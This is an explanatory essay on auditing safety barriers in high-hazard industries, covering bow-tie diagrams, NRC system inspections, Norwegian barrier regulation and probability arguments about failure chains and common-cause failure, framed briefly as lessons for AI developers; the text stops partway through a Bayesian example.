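# Auditing one major-hazard barrier from end to end, and what the practice offers for AI developers

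## Barriers, bow-tie diagrams and two ways to audit them

Companies that work with dangerous materials, such as oil and gas producers, chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators, use barriers to protect people from catastrophe. A barrier is a measure that detects a dangerous situation, stops it from developing or limits the harm. For example, a system that shuts off a leaking gas pipe and the people who operate it together form a barrier. Barriers wear out, and technicians sometimes put them back into service incorrectly after a repair, so companies and regulators send auditors to check them.

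Auditors can check barriers in two ways. An end-to-end barrier audit follows one barrier from the hazard analysis through its design, operation, testing, changes and staff to its actual condition. A management-system review covers policies, roles and procedures across the whole organisation, usually one element at a time, such as training, maintenance or the handling of changes. Sites are large and audits are short, so auditors have to choose which approach to prioritise. High-hazard industries have long experience of both. Developers of advanced AI, who rely on safeguards against catastrophic misuse and loss of control, now face the same choice.

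### A bow-tie for a gas leak

An auditor who wants to follow a barrier has to know which barriers exist and what each one is for. In the process industries that information often sits in a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, the loss of control in the middle, consequences on the right and barriers along the paths. Terms vary between companies. Two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), tried to settle them in a joint book of 2018, CCPS and EI's *Bow Ties in Risk Management*. With their terms, a small bow-tie for one section of pipe in a gas plant could look like this:

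| Part | Meaning | Gas-leak example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Something that can do harm, while still under control | Flammable gas under pressure in the pipe |
| Threats | Causes that could each lead directly to loss of control | Overpressure; corrosion of the pipe wall |
| Top event | The moment when the plant loses control of the hazard | Gas escapes from the pipe |
| Consequences | The harm that can follow | Deaths from an explosion; damage to equipment from a fire |
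| Prevention barriers | Barriers between a threat and the top event | Against overpressure, an automatic high-pressure trip and a relief valve; against corrosion, a protective lining |
| Mitigation barriers | Barriers between the top event and a consequence | Gas detection with emergency shutdown; a firewall |
| Degradation factors | Conditions that weaken or disable a barrier | Dirt on a gas detector; a shutdown valve that sticks |
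| Degradation controls | Measures that keep a barrier in working order | Cleaning and calibrating the detectors; regular valve tests |

Norwegian offshore regulation has a broader term, "performance-influencing factor", for conditions such as maintenance, workload and competence that affect whether part of a barrier works.

There is some simple logic under the picture. As CCPS and EI explain, the threats are alternatives, any of which can cause the top event, and a threat gets past a barrier only if it arises and the barrier fails. Gas therefore escapes if

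(pressure rises too far AND the trip fails AND the relief valve fails) OR (corrosion attacks the pipe AND the lining fails).

Engineers call a diagram of this kind a fault tree. The right half of the bow-tie corresponds to an event tree, which traces the possible outcomes after the gas escapes. Most bow-ties leave out the probabilities that engineers attach to those trees, but some keep them. In *The bowtie method* (2016), de Ruijter and Guldenmund propose that users state whether their bow-tie is qualitative or quantitative.

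An auditor who works from a bow-tie inherits its gaps. A team has to identify hazards by other means before drawing the diagram, and CCPS and EI warn that important scenarios can be lost when the team transfers them to it. A row of barriers can also look stronger than it is because of common-cause failure, where one fault or condition disables several barriers at once. CCPS and EI give underfunding and delayed maintenance as examples. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* guidance lists another weakness: the technique gives no framework for judging whether the chosen safeguards are sufficient.

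Leveson and Hollnagel, whom CCPS and EI cite, have a deeper objection. They have argued that a linear chain of events is an inadequate model of how complex systems of people and machines fail. CCPS and EI reply that using a bow-tie requires no assumption about how failures happen. They say the diagram shows what has to go right, and the analysis behind it can be non-linear. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the diagram still shows each barrier separately. An auditor will have to look elsewhere to find how barriers interfere with one another.

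### Who drew the first one

Most accounts credit David Gill of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British chemical company, with originating the bow-tie diagram in the late 1970s. The usual evidence is a set of ICI course notes for a hazard-analysis lecture at the University of Queensland in 1979. CCPS and EI repeat this but call the exact origin "not completely clear". *Bow-tie analysis of a fatal underground coal mine collision* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and Steiner, 2014) cites the website of a bow-tie software product for this account, and also gives a rival one in which the diagram emerged simultaneously in Australia and the Netherlands in the early 1990s. The Wikipedia article *Bow-tie diagram* names another candidate, Derek Viner, who taught at a college in Ballarat, Australia.

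The best support for Gill comes from *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues* (2017), a history by Mark Latham, formerly of ICI, for the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE). James Hawksley, later ICI's group adviser on process safety, told Latham that he remembered Gill presenting the bow-tie on an internal course in 1975. Gill's paper was in the 1979 course notes, but staff at the University of Queensland received those notes only in 2007, so the 1979 Queensland lecture may never have happened as usually described. Another former colleague recalled presenting the course with Gill to Shell in the Netherlands in 1991, to people who had not seen a bow-tie before. All this rests on memories that were decades old when Latham collected them.

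Shell's role is better established. According to Pilkington's *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, the method was little used for major hazards before 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea was destroyed. Pilkington names Shell as the first major company to adopt the method. Other companies followed during the 1990s.

### What counts as a barrier

People who draw bow-ties tend to include everything they do for safety. In their conference paper *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (not the book of the same title), Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 prevention barriers and 32 mitigation barriers. They worry that managers who see 52 barriers will believe an accident cannot happen. They would include a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable, which they find usually leaves between one and five on each threat path.

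An effective prevention barrier can by itself stop the threat from causing the top event. *Driving quality and consistency in barrier management* (Boult, Rowe and McCulloch, 2020) sets a lower standard for mitigation barriers, accepting a measure that only reduces the size of the consequence. The gas shutdown is this kind of measure, because some gas escapes before the valves close and the gas between them can keep leaking.

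Independence means that the barrier does not depend on the threat or on another barrier along the same path. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a process control system and an alarm, which count as two barriers only if they have separate instruments. Suppose that in the gas plant a control-room operator can also press a shutdown button when the gas alarm sounds. The plant still has only one barrier, with two ways of triggering it, because the operator learns of the leak from the same detectors and the button closes the same valves.

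A barrier is auditable if somebody can check it. "Staff stay alert" is not auditable, because no auditor could tell whether it was true on a given night.

To pass the effectiveness test, an active barrier, meaning one that must respond to events, needs a part that detects the change, a part that decides what to do and a part that acts. Johnson and colleagues note that people often list an emergency shutdown valve as a barrier, when the complete barrier is a pressure sensor, a logic controller and the valve. Boult and colleagues similarly give fire and gas detection as an example of an incomplete barrier. Detecting gas does not control it unless a person or system responds. A passive barrier, such as a physical firewall, needs none of these parts.

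People can supply any of the three parts. An operator who hears the alarm, judges that the leak is real and presses the button makes the decision and starts the action. The written procedure is not one of the parts, because it only describes this response and the operator may not have read it.

The same reasoning excludes training, audits and maintenance programmes. Johnson and colleagues point out that these influence many or all of the barriers without being barriers themselves. In their example, a tank could overflow, and the barrier is a high-level alarm with an automatic trip that stops the flow. It could fail because nobody recognised the need for a trip, because nobody inspected it, or because a technician put it back into service incorrectly. Hazard identification guards against the first failure, a maintenance plan against the second, and competence management with proper operating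 procedures against the third. All of these belong to the management system, and none would stop an overflow once the trip had failed.

Practitioners have not always followed this line. *The Use of Bow Ties in Process Safety Auditing* (Anderson, Caulfield and colleagues, 2016), which describes a joint audit programme by the consultancy ERM and the consumer-goods company Unilever, gives "Maintenance and Inspection of Process Equipment" as a typical barrier. Under the 2018 rules in the CCPS and EI book, it would be a degradation control at most. The boundary is still a little blurred. If a technician measures a thinning pipe wall and plant staff then replace the pipe, they have arguably detected, decided and acted against corrosion. The heading "inspection programme" is too general to show whether anyone does that.

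### The same barrier under each audit

The distinction matters to an auditor because a management-system review mostly examines the activities that support barriers, while an end-to-end barrier audit starts with a barrier and traces the activities that support it.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) distinguished two kinds of inspection in its 1996 procedure *Safety System Functional Inspection (SSFI)*. In an SSFI, inspectors take a "deep vertical slice" through one or two safety systems to check whether each can perform its safety function. They cover operations, maintenance, testing, engineering design, control of design changes and quality assurance. In what the NRC calls a programmatic inspection, they take one of those areas and sample activities in it across many systems.

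The middle column below contains example questions that apply NRC's requirements to the gas shutdown. The right-hand column contains questions about the whole site, based on the elements that Anderson and colleagues list for a process-safety audit, including hazard analysis, training, mechanical integrity and management of change.

| Subject | End-to-end audit of the gas shutdown | Management-system review |
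|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and design | What size of leak must the detectors find, and how fast must the valves close? *Evidence: design calculations, detector layout* | Does the site analyse its hazards and keep the analyses current? *Evidence: the procedure, a list of studies with dates* |
| Installed condition | Do the detectors and valves in the plant match the drawings? *Evidence: an inspection on foot, with the drawings in hand* | Does someone control the drawings and their revisions? *Evidence: the document register* |
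| Changes | Has any later work altered where gas would collect or what the valves must do? *Evidence: every modification to this system* | Do staff follow the procedure for changes? *Evidence: a sample of change forms* |
| Operators | Can the operator on shift show what to do when this alarm sounds? *Evidence: a walk-through at the control panel, interviews* | Have all staff completed the training for their roles? *Evidence: training records* |
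| Maintenance | Which faults keep coming back in these detectors and valves? *Evidence: their repair history* | Does the site do its maintenance on time? *Evidence: the schedule and the backlog* |
| Tests | Do the tests show that the system would work in a real leak? *Evidence: test methods, pass criteria and results; a test the auditor watches* | Does the site have a test programme and keep to it? *Evidence: the programme, completion rates* |
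| Known faults | Has anyone repaired the faults already on record, and why did earlier checks miss the others? *Evidence: open faults, past audits of this system* | Does the site track and close its corrective actions? *Evidence: the action log* |

The two audits can reach different conclusions. Suppose technicians test the shutdown twice a year by sending an electrical signal to the controller and timing the valves. A reviewer who samples the test programme finds every test complete and on time, but an auditor who follows the barrier notices that no test has ever put gas on a detector, so nobody knows whether the first part of the chain works. Suppose instead that the maintenance backlog has grown for two years, but the technicians have kept this one system in good order because they know how important it is. The barrier audit finds no problem, but the management-system review finds the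 backlog, which may be weakening dozens of other barriers.

NRC justifies the deep slice on the grounds that plants do not normally push safety systems to their design limits, either in operation or in periodic tests. A good operating record therefore proves little about how those systems would perform in a severe accident. NRC advises inspectors to choose a system that the plant relies on to limit an accident and that engineers have modified heavily over the years, since each modification could have undermined the original design. At older plants, the design records are scattered among the site, the company's offices and the original contractors, and NRC found that retrieving them could take both inspectors and operators a great deal of time.

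### Audits that mix the two

Few audits are purely of one kind. An NRC inspection of a single system, for example, also tests the plant's management system. When an inspector finds a weakness in the chosen system, the team widens the inspection to see whether the fault lies in the programme behind it. In NRC's example, a wrong torque-switch setting on a motor-operated valve in a feedwater system should lead the team to do a preliminary review of how the plant controls torque switches in general. The inspectors also compare their findings with those of the plant's own quality checks and ask why those checks missed any problems.

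Unilever's audits combine the two differently. Before visiting a site, the team drafts bow-ties for several possible top events, and site staff correct them in a workshop. The auditors then review the management-system elements through interviews and documents, checking as they go whether the barriers in the bow-ties exist and how strong they are. They use the barriers to guide what they look for, and report their findings under the twenty elements of Unilever's process-safety standard. Anderson and colleagues, who helped design this approach, think highly of it but don't compare it with audits done without bow-ties.

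An audit's name does not reliably show what it covers, either. NRC still uses the phrase "vertical slice", for instance in *Instrumentation and Control (I&C) Systems and Components* (2026), a procedure for advanced reactors under construction. There it refers to a check that companies are carrying out their quality-assurance programme in work on those systems. Inspectors verify the installed equipment and its tests under a separate heading.

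## What Norwegian regulation requires of a barrier

An auditor who follows a barrier from end to end needs to know what the barrier must do and how well it must do it. Norwegian regulation requires oil and gas companies to define both. The regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), called the Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (PSA) until the end of 2023. Most of its rules are performance-based, meaning they set a safety goal and let the company choose how to meet it. Havtil's *What characterises the regulations* argues that this approach keeps new technology from making the rules obsolete and keeps each company responsible for operating safely. Havtil also publishes guidelines that explain what compliance involves.

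### Section 5 and Section 4

Section 5 of the Management Regulations sets the rule on barriers. Its current text, in Havtil's *§ 5 Barriers*, has not changed since January 2015. A company must have barriers that can at all times identify conditions that could lead to an accident, reduce the chance of an accident occurring and developing, and limit the harm. If more than one barrier is needed, the barriers must be sufficiently independent, which according to the guideline means guarding against common-cause failure.

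The rest of Section 5 covers how companies manage their barriers. The operator of a facility must set strategies and principles for designing, using and maintaining barriers so that they work throughout the facility's life. Staff must know which barriers exist, what each one is for and which performance requirements apply to its parts. They must also know which barriers are weakened or out of action, and the company must repair or compensate for these. An auditor can check several of these duties on a single barrier by talking to the people who work with it.

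The guideline also defines the parts of a barrier, which it calls barrier elements. Technical elements are equipment and systems. Organisational elements are people with defined roles and specific competence, and operational elements are the actions those people must take. "Performance" means verifiable requirements for properties such as capacity, reliability or the ability to withstand loads.

Havtil's *§ 4 Risk reduction* requires a company to choose technical, operational and organisational solutions that make errors and accidents less likely, and then to establish Section 5 barriers as well. PSA calls the Section 4 solutions "safe and robust solutions". They keep operation normal, whereas a barrier acts when something has already started to go wrong. In a gas plant, a pipe with thick walls and few joints would come under Section 4, and gas detection with emergency shutdown under Section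 5. A protective lining against corrosion probably belongs under Section 4 because it works during normal operation, although a bow-tie would usually show it as a barrier.

Some equipment can be both a safe and robust solution and a barrier element. A platform's steel structure is mainly a safe and robust solution, but it becomes a barrier element if a ship hits the platform and the structure has to prevent a collapse. The classification matters because the Section 5 duty to define verifiable performance requirements applies only to barriers.

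### Three versions of the barrier memorandum

Norway has had a general requirement for barriers since 2002, but companies took a long time to implement it. PSA found through audits, investigations and surveys that companies understood the rule differently and therefore complied with it unevenly. To explain the rule, PSA issued a barrier memorandum in December 2011 and revised it in January 2013 and March 2017. The memorandum has never been part of the regulations.

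The second version, PSA's *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2013), bases its process on ISO 31000, an international standard on risk management. A company identifies what could go wrong, chooses barriers and sets requirements for them, analyses the remaining risk, and monitors whether its assumptions still hold. The 2013 version already had the three types of element, but its advice on the human elements was sometimes imprecise. For ear protectors, PSA suggested warning signs and instruction as possible performance requirements for operational elements, though neither would show whether a worker in a noisy area was wearing the protectors.

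PSA also warned in 2013 that barrier management does not cover everything a safe operation needs. Companies had to manage culture, contracts and efficiency drives too, and might need other theories of accidents to do so. One theory it named was resilience engineering, whose proponents include Hollnagel, a critic of linear accident models.

By the time PSA published *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), audits had shown that companies were managing their equipment but neglecting the human part of barriers, and had identified what people contribute only to a limited extent. Hauge and Øien (2016), in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, had also found that the industry focused mainly on technical barriers. PSA therefore explained in more detail how people and equipment work together in a barrier. It also added chapters on design and operation,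 and an appendix of examples from fields such as drilling and security.

The definition of a barrier also changed. In 2013 it covered any element meant to reduce the possibility of a specific error, hazard or accident, so it could include good design. Under the 2017 definition, which is closer to the purpose of Section 5, a barrier identifies dangerous conditions, prevents or influences an actual sequence of events, or limits the damage. PSA said the fundamental meaning had not changed.

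### From the function down to the details

PSA describes a barrier as a hierarchy, using a gas leak as an example. Once the shutdown valves have isolated a leaking section of pipe, the plant can shorten the leak by sending the gas trapped inside to the flare, a stack where it burns safely. PSA calls this task "reduce pressure in leaking segment".

The barrier function at the top of the hierarchy is to reduce explosion risk. PSA divides it into four sub-functions: reduce the duration and size of leaks, limit the build-up of gas clouds, reduce explosion loads, and design the area to withstand them. It divides the first into detecting the leak, isolating the leaking segment, and reducing the pressure in it.

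The barrier elements come below the sub-functions. For pressure relief, the technical elements include push buttons, valves and the logic that processes signals from the fire and gas detectors. If a control-room operator has to start the relief by hand, the operator is an organisational element and their actions are an operational element. In another of PSA's examples, gas detection automatically shuts down production and disconnects ignition sources, and the operator then starts the pressure relief. A test of the automatic part would not show whether the operator starts the relief in time.

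Each element has performance requirements. Below those are the performance-influencing factors, which affect whether the element can meet the requirements. PSA does not set figures for this example, so the requirements in the table are illustrations. The factors come from PSA's general lists.

| Barrier element | Possible performance requirement | Performance-influencing factors |
|---|---|---|
| Technical: buttons, logic and relief valves | The valves open within 10 seconds of the command | Age, quality of materials, maintenance |
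| Organisational: control-room operator | Someone trained on this panel is in the control room at all times | Workload, screen design, familiarity with the plant |
| Operational: the operator's decision and action | The operator starts relief of the correct segment within three minutes of a confirmed alarm | Noise, quality of the procedure, quality of drills |

PSA counts something as a barrier element only if it has a specific role in the barrier's function and someone can set a verifiable requirement for it. Written procedures therefore don't count, just as they don't in a bow-tie, and neither do safe job analyses, in which workers review the hazards of a job before starting it. In 2013 PSA excluded culture because a company can survey its culture but would struggle to set a verifiable requirement for it. It also excluded management, except for managers who have a task in the emergency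 itself. For example, a manager who must order the shutdown before a platform is abandoned is an organisational element, and giving the order is an operational element.

Training can be a requirement for personnel or a performance-influencing factor, which is something that affects how they perform their tasks. PSA's 2017 diagram lists drills as both. The 2013 version gives a rule of thumb that a specific course someone needs for a barrier task can be a performance requirement, but a general trade certificate is a performance-influencing factor. The distinction matters to an auditor because a missed requirement is a defect in the barrier, while a poor performance-influencing factor is a reason to examine the barrier more closely.

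### What the requirements should cover

PSA groups performance requirements under functionality, integrity and robustness. Functionality is the effect an element has on the chain of events, assuming it is present. For the relief valves, this would include how quickly they lower the pressure. Integrity is the ability to be in place and intact at all times, so a valve with ample capacity that often sticks has good functionality and poor integrity. Robustness is the ability to cope with conditions somewhat different from those the element was designed for, and to survive the accident itself. A valve may pass every routine test and still lack robustness if fire can burn through its control cable before the operator presses the button.

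The same terms apply to people. PSA's examples of functionality are specific competence and participation in drills. Integrity could mean availability and the time people need to mobilise, and robustness could mean having competent deputies for key roles. Companies normally base these requirements on the most serious incident, which may need the largest capacity or the fastest response. Some requirements will be qualitative. PSA notes that attending a course is not always enough, and that the company must also assess what the person can do.

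To connect people with equipment, PSA proposes asking, "Who does what with which equipment in failure, hazard and accident situations?" The "who" is the organisational element, the "what" is the operational element and the equipment is the technical element. An answer such as "the crew responds to the alarm" is too vague because it names neither a person nor an action.

PSA's drilling example shows how much a full answer contains. During drilling, fluid from the rock can flow into the well, which drillers call a kick. A mudlogger monitors the volume of the drilling fluid and warns the driller if it changes. The driller then decides what to do, which may include closing the blowout preventer, a large valve assembly that seals the well. The equipment includes level gauges and a flow meter, and PSA suggests two independent measuring systems. For the people, it suggests criteria for recognising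 a kick, response times and confirmation of spoken messages. An auditor who checked only the gauges and the driller's certificates would miss how the warning passes from the mudlogger to the driller.

### How to verify each type of element

Companies verify technical elements mostly through testing, inspection and maintenance, but it is hard to make a test resemble an emergency. In the 2013 version of its guidance, PSA advised companies to test valves under real operating conditions, which are much more demanding than an unpressurised line. For example, deluge valves, which release water onto a fire, should open after the fire pumps have pressurised the pipe behind them. Wing valves, which shut off the flow from a well, should be able to close against the flow that a broken pipe downstream would cause.

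If a company cannot create those conditions before production starts, PSA advises it to run the test as soon as practicable afterwards. An auditor can then check whether the company did so.

For people, PSA recommends drills, simulator training and table-top exercises, in which staff talk through an emergency step by step. The company then has to evaluate the exercise against the performance requirements, since a record that a drill took place does not show that the operator acted in time. Competence fades, so staff have to repeat the training, using the systems and areas they work with. PSA accepts that a company may not be able to drill every major accident, and suggests using investigations of past accidents to teach staff who must do what.

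Real alarms and incidents provide evidence of how a barrier performs outside planned tests. PSA wants companies to record them and use them to check whether the barrier met its requirements. In the gas plant, the company could use the control system's log to find out when the alarm sounded and when the operator pressed the button. Most real alarms will come from events less severe than the one the barrier was designed for, so they test the response to ordinary events better than the response to extreme ones.

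Hauge and Øien arrange these checks by timescale. Staff can use a display of barrier status to plan each day's work, while other tools detect slow deterioration. Annual reviews, audits, inspections and management reviews cover long-term performance. PSA likes such tools but says none gives a complete picture. It warns that without committed managers, barrier management soon becomes documentation of "how good we are", with static indicators that only appear to show control.

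### Whether the memorandum favours deep audits

PSA says that its audits rest on the requirements in the regulations and that the memorandum adds no new ones. Although PSA emphasizes individual elements, it does not rank methods of auditing or argue for deep audits over management-system checklists.

Much of the memorandum is about management systems. PSA places barrier management inside risk management, and risk management inside corporate governance. It says companies can use general management standards, including the ISO 9000 series on quality, as a basis. It also expects them to look at non-conformities together, since several small ones can combine into a serious weakness. More generally, Havtil expects companies to demonstrate through their own systems that they follow up and manage risk well, which an inspector can hardly assess without reviewing those systems.

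The memorandum makes a barrier traceable, mainly through the barrier strategy, a plan that sets out which dangerous situations could arise in an area, which barrier functions will handle them and where to find the performance requirements. The strategy should also identify the assumptions each barrier depends on. An auditor can start with a relief valve and work back to the leak it must handle, then forward to its test results and the drills of the operator who opens it. PSA suggests that companies make their maintenance records detailed enough to link requirements and past results to each barrier element. The auditor would then not have to search general records for the whole plant.

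PSA expects companies to check how modifications affect barriers, including changes to staffing levels and the division of responsibilities. For example, if a company moves a task from the platform to an onshore office, someone has to check whether the person with the task can act in time, even if the equipment is unchanged.

PSA also describes a weakness that an end-to-end audit is well placed to find. Different disciplines may be responsible for a safety-critical valve, its instruments and the pipe, and problems often arise at the boundaries between them. A reviewer who examines each discipline separately could miss a fault in how they fit together. This is a good reason to follow a barrier across departments, but it does not show that doing so is a better use of an auditor's time than a wider review. Hauge and Øien caution that focusing on single barriers may not prevent accidents in which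 several fail.

### Weak requirements for human actions

Companies still find the operational elements difficult. In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) describe what they have seen as human-factors inspectors at the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator. Offshore companies in the UK usually have mature performance standards for equipment, but tend to rely on job descriptions and competence systems for people. They generally have no performance standards for the actions those people must take, and most of their management systems do not explain how to write one. Companies label certain procedures "safety critical" but rarely connect them to a barrier's performance.

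Norway's regulations spell out the three types of element, and the UK's do not. To see whether this helps, Bunn and colleagues also analysed Havtil's inspection reports on barrier management, and found gaps similar to those in the UK. Norwegian companies had either not developed performance requirements for operational elements or not got far enough with them. Naming the elements in regulation has therefore not been enough. The problem may still be less common in Norway than in the UK, but the paper reports common themes rather than frequencies, so the two can't be compared. The inspectors suspect a lack of method, and they say that UK inspection of these elements has been inconsistent.

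In 2016 the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, a British professional body, advised that a standard for human performance should be specific to the threat and say who is involved, how competent each person must be, how quickly they must act and what counts as success. It should also record how staff will carry out the operations critical to the barrier's function. For pressure relief, "operators respond promptly to gas alarms" would meet almost none of these requirements. A better standard would name the control-room operator, the alarm, the panel, the time limit and the final pressure.

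Bunn and colleagues propose that companies use safety critical task analysis to fill in those details. Analysts list the tasks that could contribute to a major accident if someone performed them wrongly, and divide each task into steps. They then ask the people who do the work what errors are likely at each step, what makes those errors more likely and whether existing controls are adequate. In the gas plant, this might reveal that two segments have adjacent buttons with similar labels, a problem that a time limit alone would not reveal. Many UK companies already have such programmes, but they often hire consultants to run them separately from barrier management, so the findings are left out of the performance standards.

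Havtil has taken up the problem for floating facilities, where its audits had found repeated faults in areas such as ballast systems and positioning. Its *How to reduce the risk of errors when handling maritime incidents* presents a framework that links barrier functions to patterns of behaviour as well as to performance requirements.

### Security and cybersecurity barriers

The security appendix of the 2017 memorandum applies the same hierarchy to deliberate attacks. In one scenario, three highly motivated people with limited knowledge try to break into a supply base and put explosives in a basket bound for an offshore facility. The barrier function is to prevent unauthorised access. Its technical elements include cameras, fences and alarms; its organisational elements include guards; and its operational elements include patrolling and responding to alarms.

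PSA gives firmer requirements here than in the gas-leak example. The cameras must make it possible to identify a person who is walking, creeping or jumping, in all weather and at any hour. The guards must verify an alarm and notify the police within two minutes. PSA lists sleep, food and eyesight among the factors that could affect the guards' performance.

The two-minute limit makes sense only in relation to the rest of the defence. PSA cites the principle of balanced security, under which the physical obstacles must delay intruders for longer than the response takes. If the fences and doors hold them for eight minutes and the police arrive after ten, the barrier fails even though the guards called on time. Unlike a gas leak, intruders can also look for the place that the cameras do not cover, a difference the hierarchy does not capture.

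PSA says these principles are equally relevant to cybersecurity, but the memorandum does not specifically define a cybersecurity barrier. In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) did not find a definition in the relevant standards either. The standards mostly use other words, such as "countermeasure" and "safeguard". They propose defining a cybersecurity barrier as a measure intended to detect abnormal conditions, prevent them from developing into cyber-attack situations or limit the damage from attacks.

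Øien and colleagues applied the definition by sorting the requirements in two parts of IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. They judged 34 of 87 requirements in one part and 28 of 51 in the other to be related to barriers. For example, they class checking that a component is free of malware before installing it as a safe and robust solution, because it belongs to normal operation. Software that detects malware and stops it from running is a barrier, and testing and updating that software is a performance-influencing factor. They accept that their definition cannot settle every case and that the sorting needs cybersecurity experts.

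They also noticed that many cybersecurity requirements call for a measure to be in place without specifying how well it must work. A company could comply with all of these and still have no performance requirement of the kind Section 5 demands. Øien and colleagues give a simplified example of what is missing, in which a daily back-up must be 90% reliable. Staff check ten back-ups from the past two weeks. One failure or none gives a green status, two to four give yellow, and five or more give red. Yellow and red both mean the barrier is impaired.

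Anyone can verify this rule, but ten checks are too few to measure reliability well. If back-ups fail independently, a system that is exactly 90% reliable will show yellow or red about a quarter of the time. An 80% reliable system, which fails twice as often as it should, will still show green more than a third of the time.

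## What the audit of one barrier can show in principle

An auditor who follows one barrier leaves most of a site unexamined, even with clear performance requirements and plenty of time. Simple probability shows how much that auditor can conclude. The percentages here are invented for illustration, except those from named sources.

### A chain of detection, decision and action

A barrier that has to detect, decide and act works only if all of those steps work. Suppose the detectors in the gas plant notice 99% of dangerous leaks. When they do, the operator makes the right decision in time 95% of the time, and when the operator presses the button, the valves close 98% of the time. The share of leaks in which the barrier works is then

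0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.922

so it fails in about 7.8% of leaks. This is its probability of failure on demand, the chance that a barrier does not work when the plant needs it.

Even with perfect detectors, the barrier would fail in 6.9% of leaks. If the company instead trained its operators to decide correctly 99% of the time, the barrier would fail in about 4%. An auditor who checked only the detectors would find a failure rate of 1% and could easily conclude that the barrier is excellent. This is the simplest argument for an end-to-end audit, and it has some practical relevance, since Norway's regulator found companies managing their equipment while neglecting the human part of barriers.

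To do the multiplication, an auditor needs the operator's success rate in leaks that the detectors notice, and the valves' success rate in cases where the operator presses the button. If the auditor has only overall figures for each part, measured on different occasions, the barrier's failure rate must still lie between 5% and 8%. It is 5% if the detectors and valves fail only in leaks where the operator fails too, and 8% if no two parts ever fail in the same leak. In either case, the detectors' 1% failure rate is far too low an estimate of the barrier's failure rate.

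The figures for each part could also be wrong. If the company measured the operator's 95% in announced daytime drills, and the real figure on a busy night is 70%, the barrier fails in about 32% of leaks.

### Barriers that fail together

Most sites have several barriers against a serious accident. Suppose a plant has three, each of which fails 10% of the times it is needed. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in every 1,000 times they are needed (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

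Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a power failure, disables all three barriers in 2% of demands. In the other 98% they fail independently, as before. The chance that all three fail is now

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.021

or about 2.1%, which is 21 times higher. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so improving one barrier barely helps. If the company cuts one barrier's own failure rate from 10% to 1%, the total only falls from 2.10% to 2.01%. Without the shared cause, the same improvement would have made a joint failure ten times rarer. Halving the chance of the power failure would bring the total down to 1.1%.

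Dependence between failures therefore matters much more for a set of backup barriers than for the parts of one chain. If three barriers each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all three fail together could be anywhere from zero to 10%, depending on how their failures overlap.

Someone who tested just one of these barriers would hardly notice the shared cause. The barrier would fail in 11.8% of demands instead of 10%, and it would take well over a thousand tests to tell those rates apart reliably. An auditor who traces the barrier back to its power supply can find the problem without statistics, but only by asking what else uses that supply.

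Engineers describe common-cause failure with a beta-factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect similar components. The oil and gas industry took its values mostly from expert judgement and nuclear data. To get better values, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) worked with staff who knew the equipment to review about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian facilities. Their study for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, suggested beta-factors of 11% to 20% for different types of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in SINTEF's earlier handbook.

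Suppose two shutdown valves back each other up and each fails on 1% of demands. If their failures were independent, both would fail once in 10,000 demands. With the old beta-factor of 5%, both would fail about once in 1,700 demands, and with the new value of 12%, about once in 780.

These values are rough. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues had only 12 common-cause events, which accounted for 68 of the 279 dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught. Three ways of estimating the beta-factor from those data gave values between 10% and 24%. Hauge and colleagues also counted valves that failed together in different parts of a plant, even when neither backed up the other. SINTEF's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the common-cause values using much more operating data. The finding that failures were less independent than designers had assumed seems more reliable than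 any particular percentage.

For an auditor, the most useful part of the study may be its distinction between a root cause and a coupling factor. A root cause makes a component fail, and a coupling factor exposes other components to the same cause. For example, a wrong calibration method is a root cause, and having one technician calibrate every instrument on a vessel is a coupling factor. When the reviewers found a systematic failure, one caused by a mistake rather than natural wear, they asked whether the mistake could have affected other components. In one case a valve had too little lubrication, and the same crew maintained other valves with the same procedure. Staff at the facilities had often not asked this question, and they had missed the common cause behind many groups of failures, even when the same fault turned up in test after test.

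Coupling can also come from the organisation. Øien, Hauge and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a holistic approach for barrier management in the petroleum industry*, warn that companies focused on equipment and front-line work may overlook organisational problems that act as "catalysts for common cause failures". In a paper included in the report, Størseth, Hauge and Tinmannsvik found "a total lack of barrier independence" in the 2010 Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, because each defence relied on the next one to deal with the risk.

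The calculation with the power failure does not capture that kind of dependence, in which no single event disables all the barriers. Suppose a fault has to get past three checks in a row, and a careful team misses 10% of faults at each. If a pass at one check makes the next team relax, the second team might miss 40% of the faults that reach it and the third 60%. The share of faults that get through is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 2.4%, instead of the 0.1% that would get through if every team stayed careful. An auditor who tested the second check separately, with no earlier pass to reassure the team, would still measure a miss rate of 10%.

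To find this problem, the auditor would have to look at what one team tells the next and what the next team does with it. Øien and colleagues recommend that companies look for organisational causes that could weaken several barriers, but they say this may take a separate search method, which they don't have ready. Neither an end-to-end audit of one barrier nor a management-system review automatically includes such a search.

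### From one barrier to the rest of the site

Auditors usually want to know about the barriers they did not examine as well. They can infer something about those barriers if some firms look after all their barriers better than others do. Call a barrier sound if it meets its performance requirements on the day of the audit. Suppose 95% of barriers are sound in well-run firms and 60% in badly run firms, and the auditor initially thinks a firm is equally likely to be either. Before the audit, the chance that any given barrier is sound is

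0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

or 77.5%. The auditor then picks a barrier at random and finds it sound. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after some evidence, says that the chance that the firm is well run is the share of sound results that come from well-run firms:

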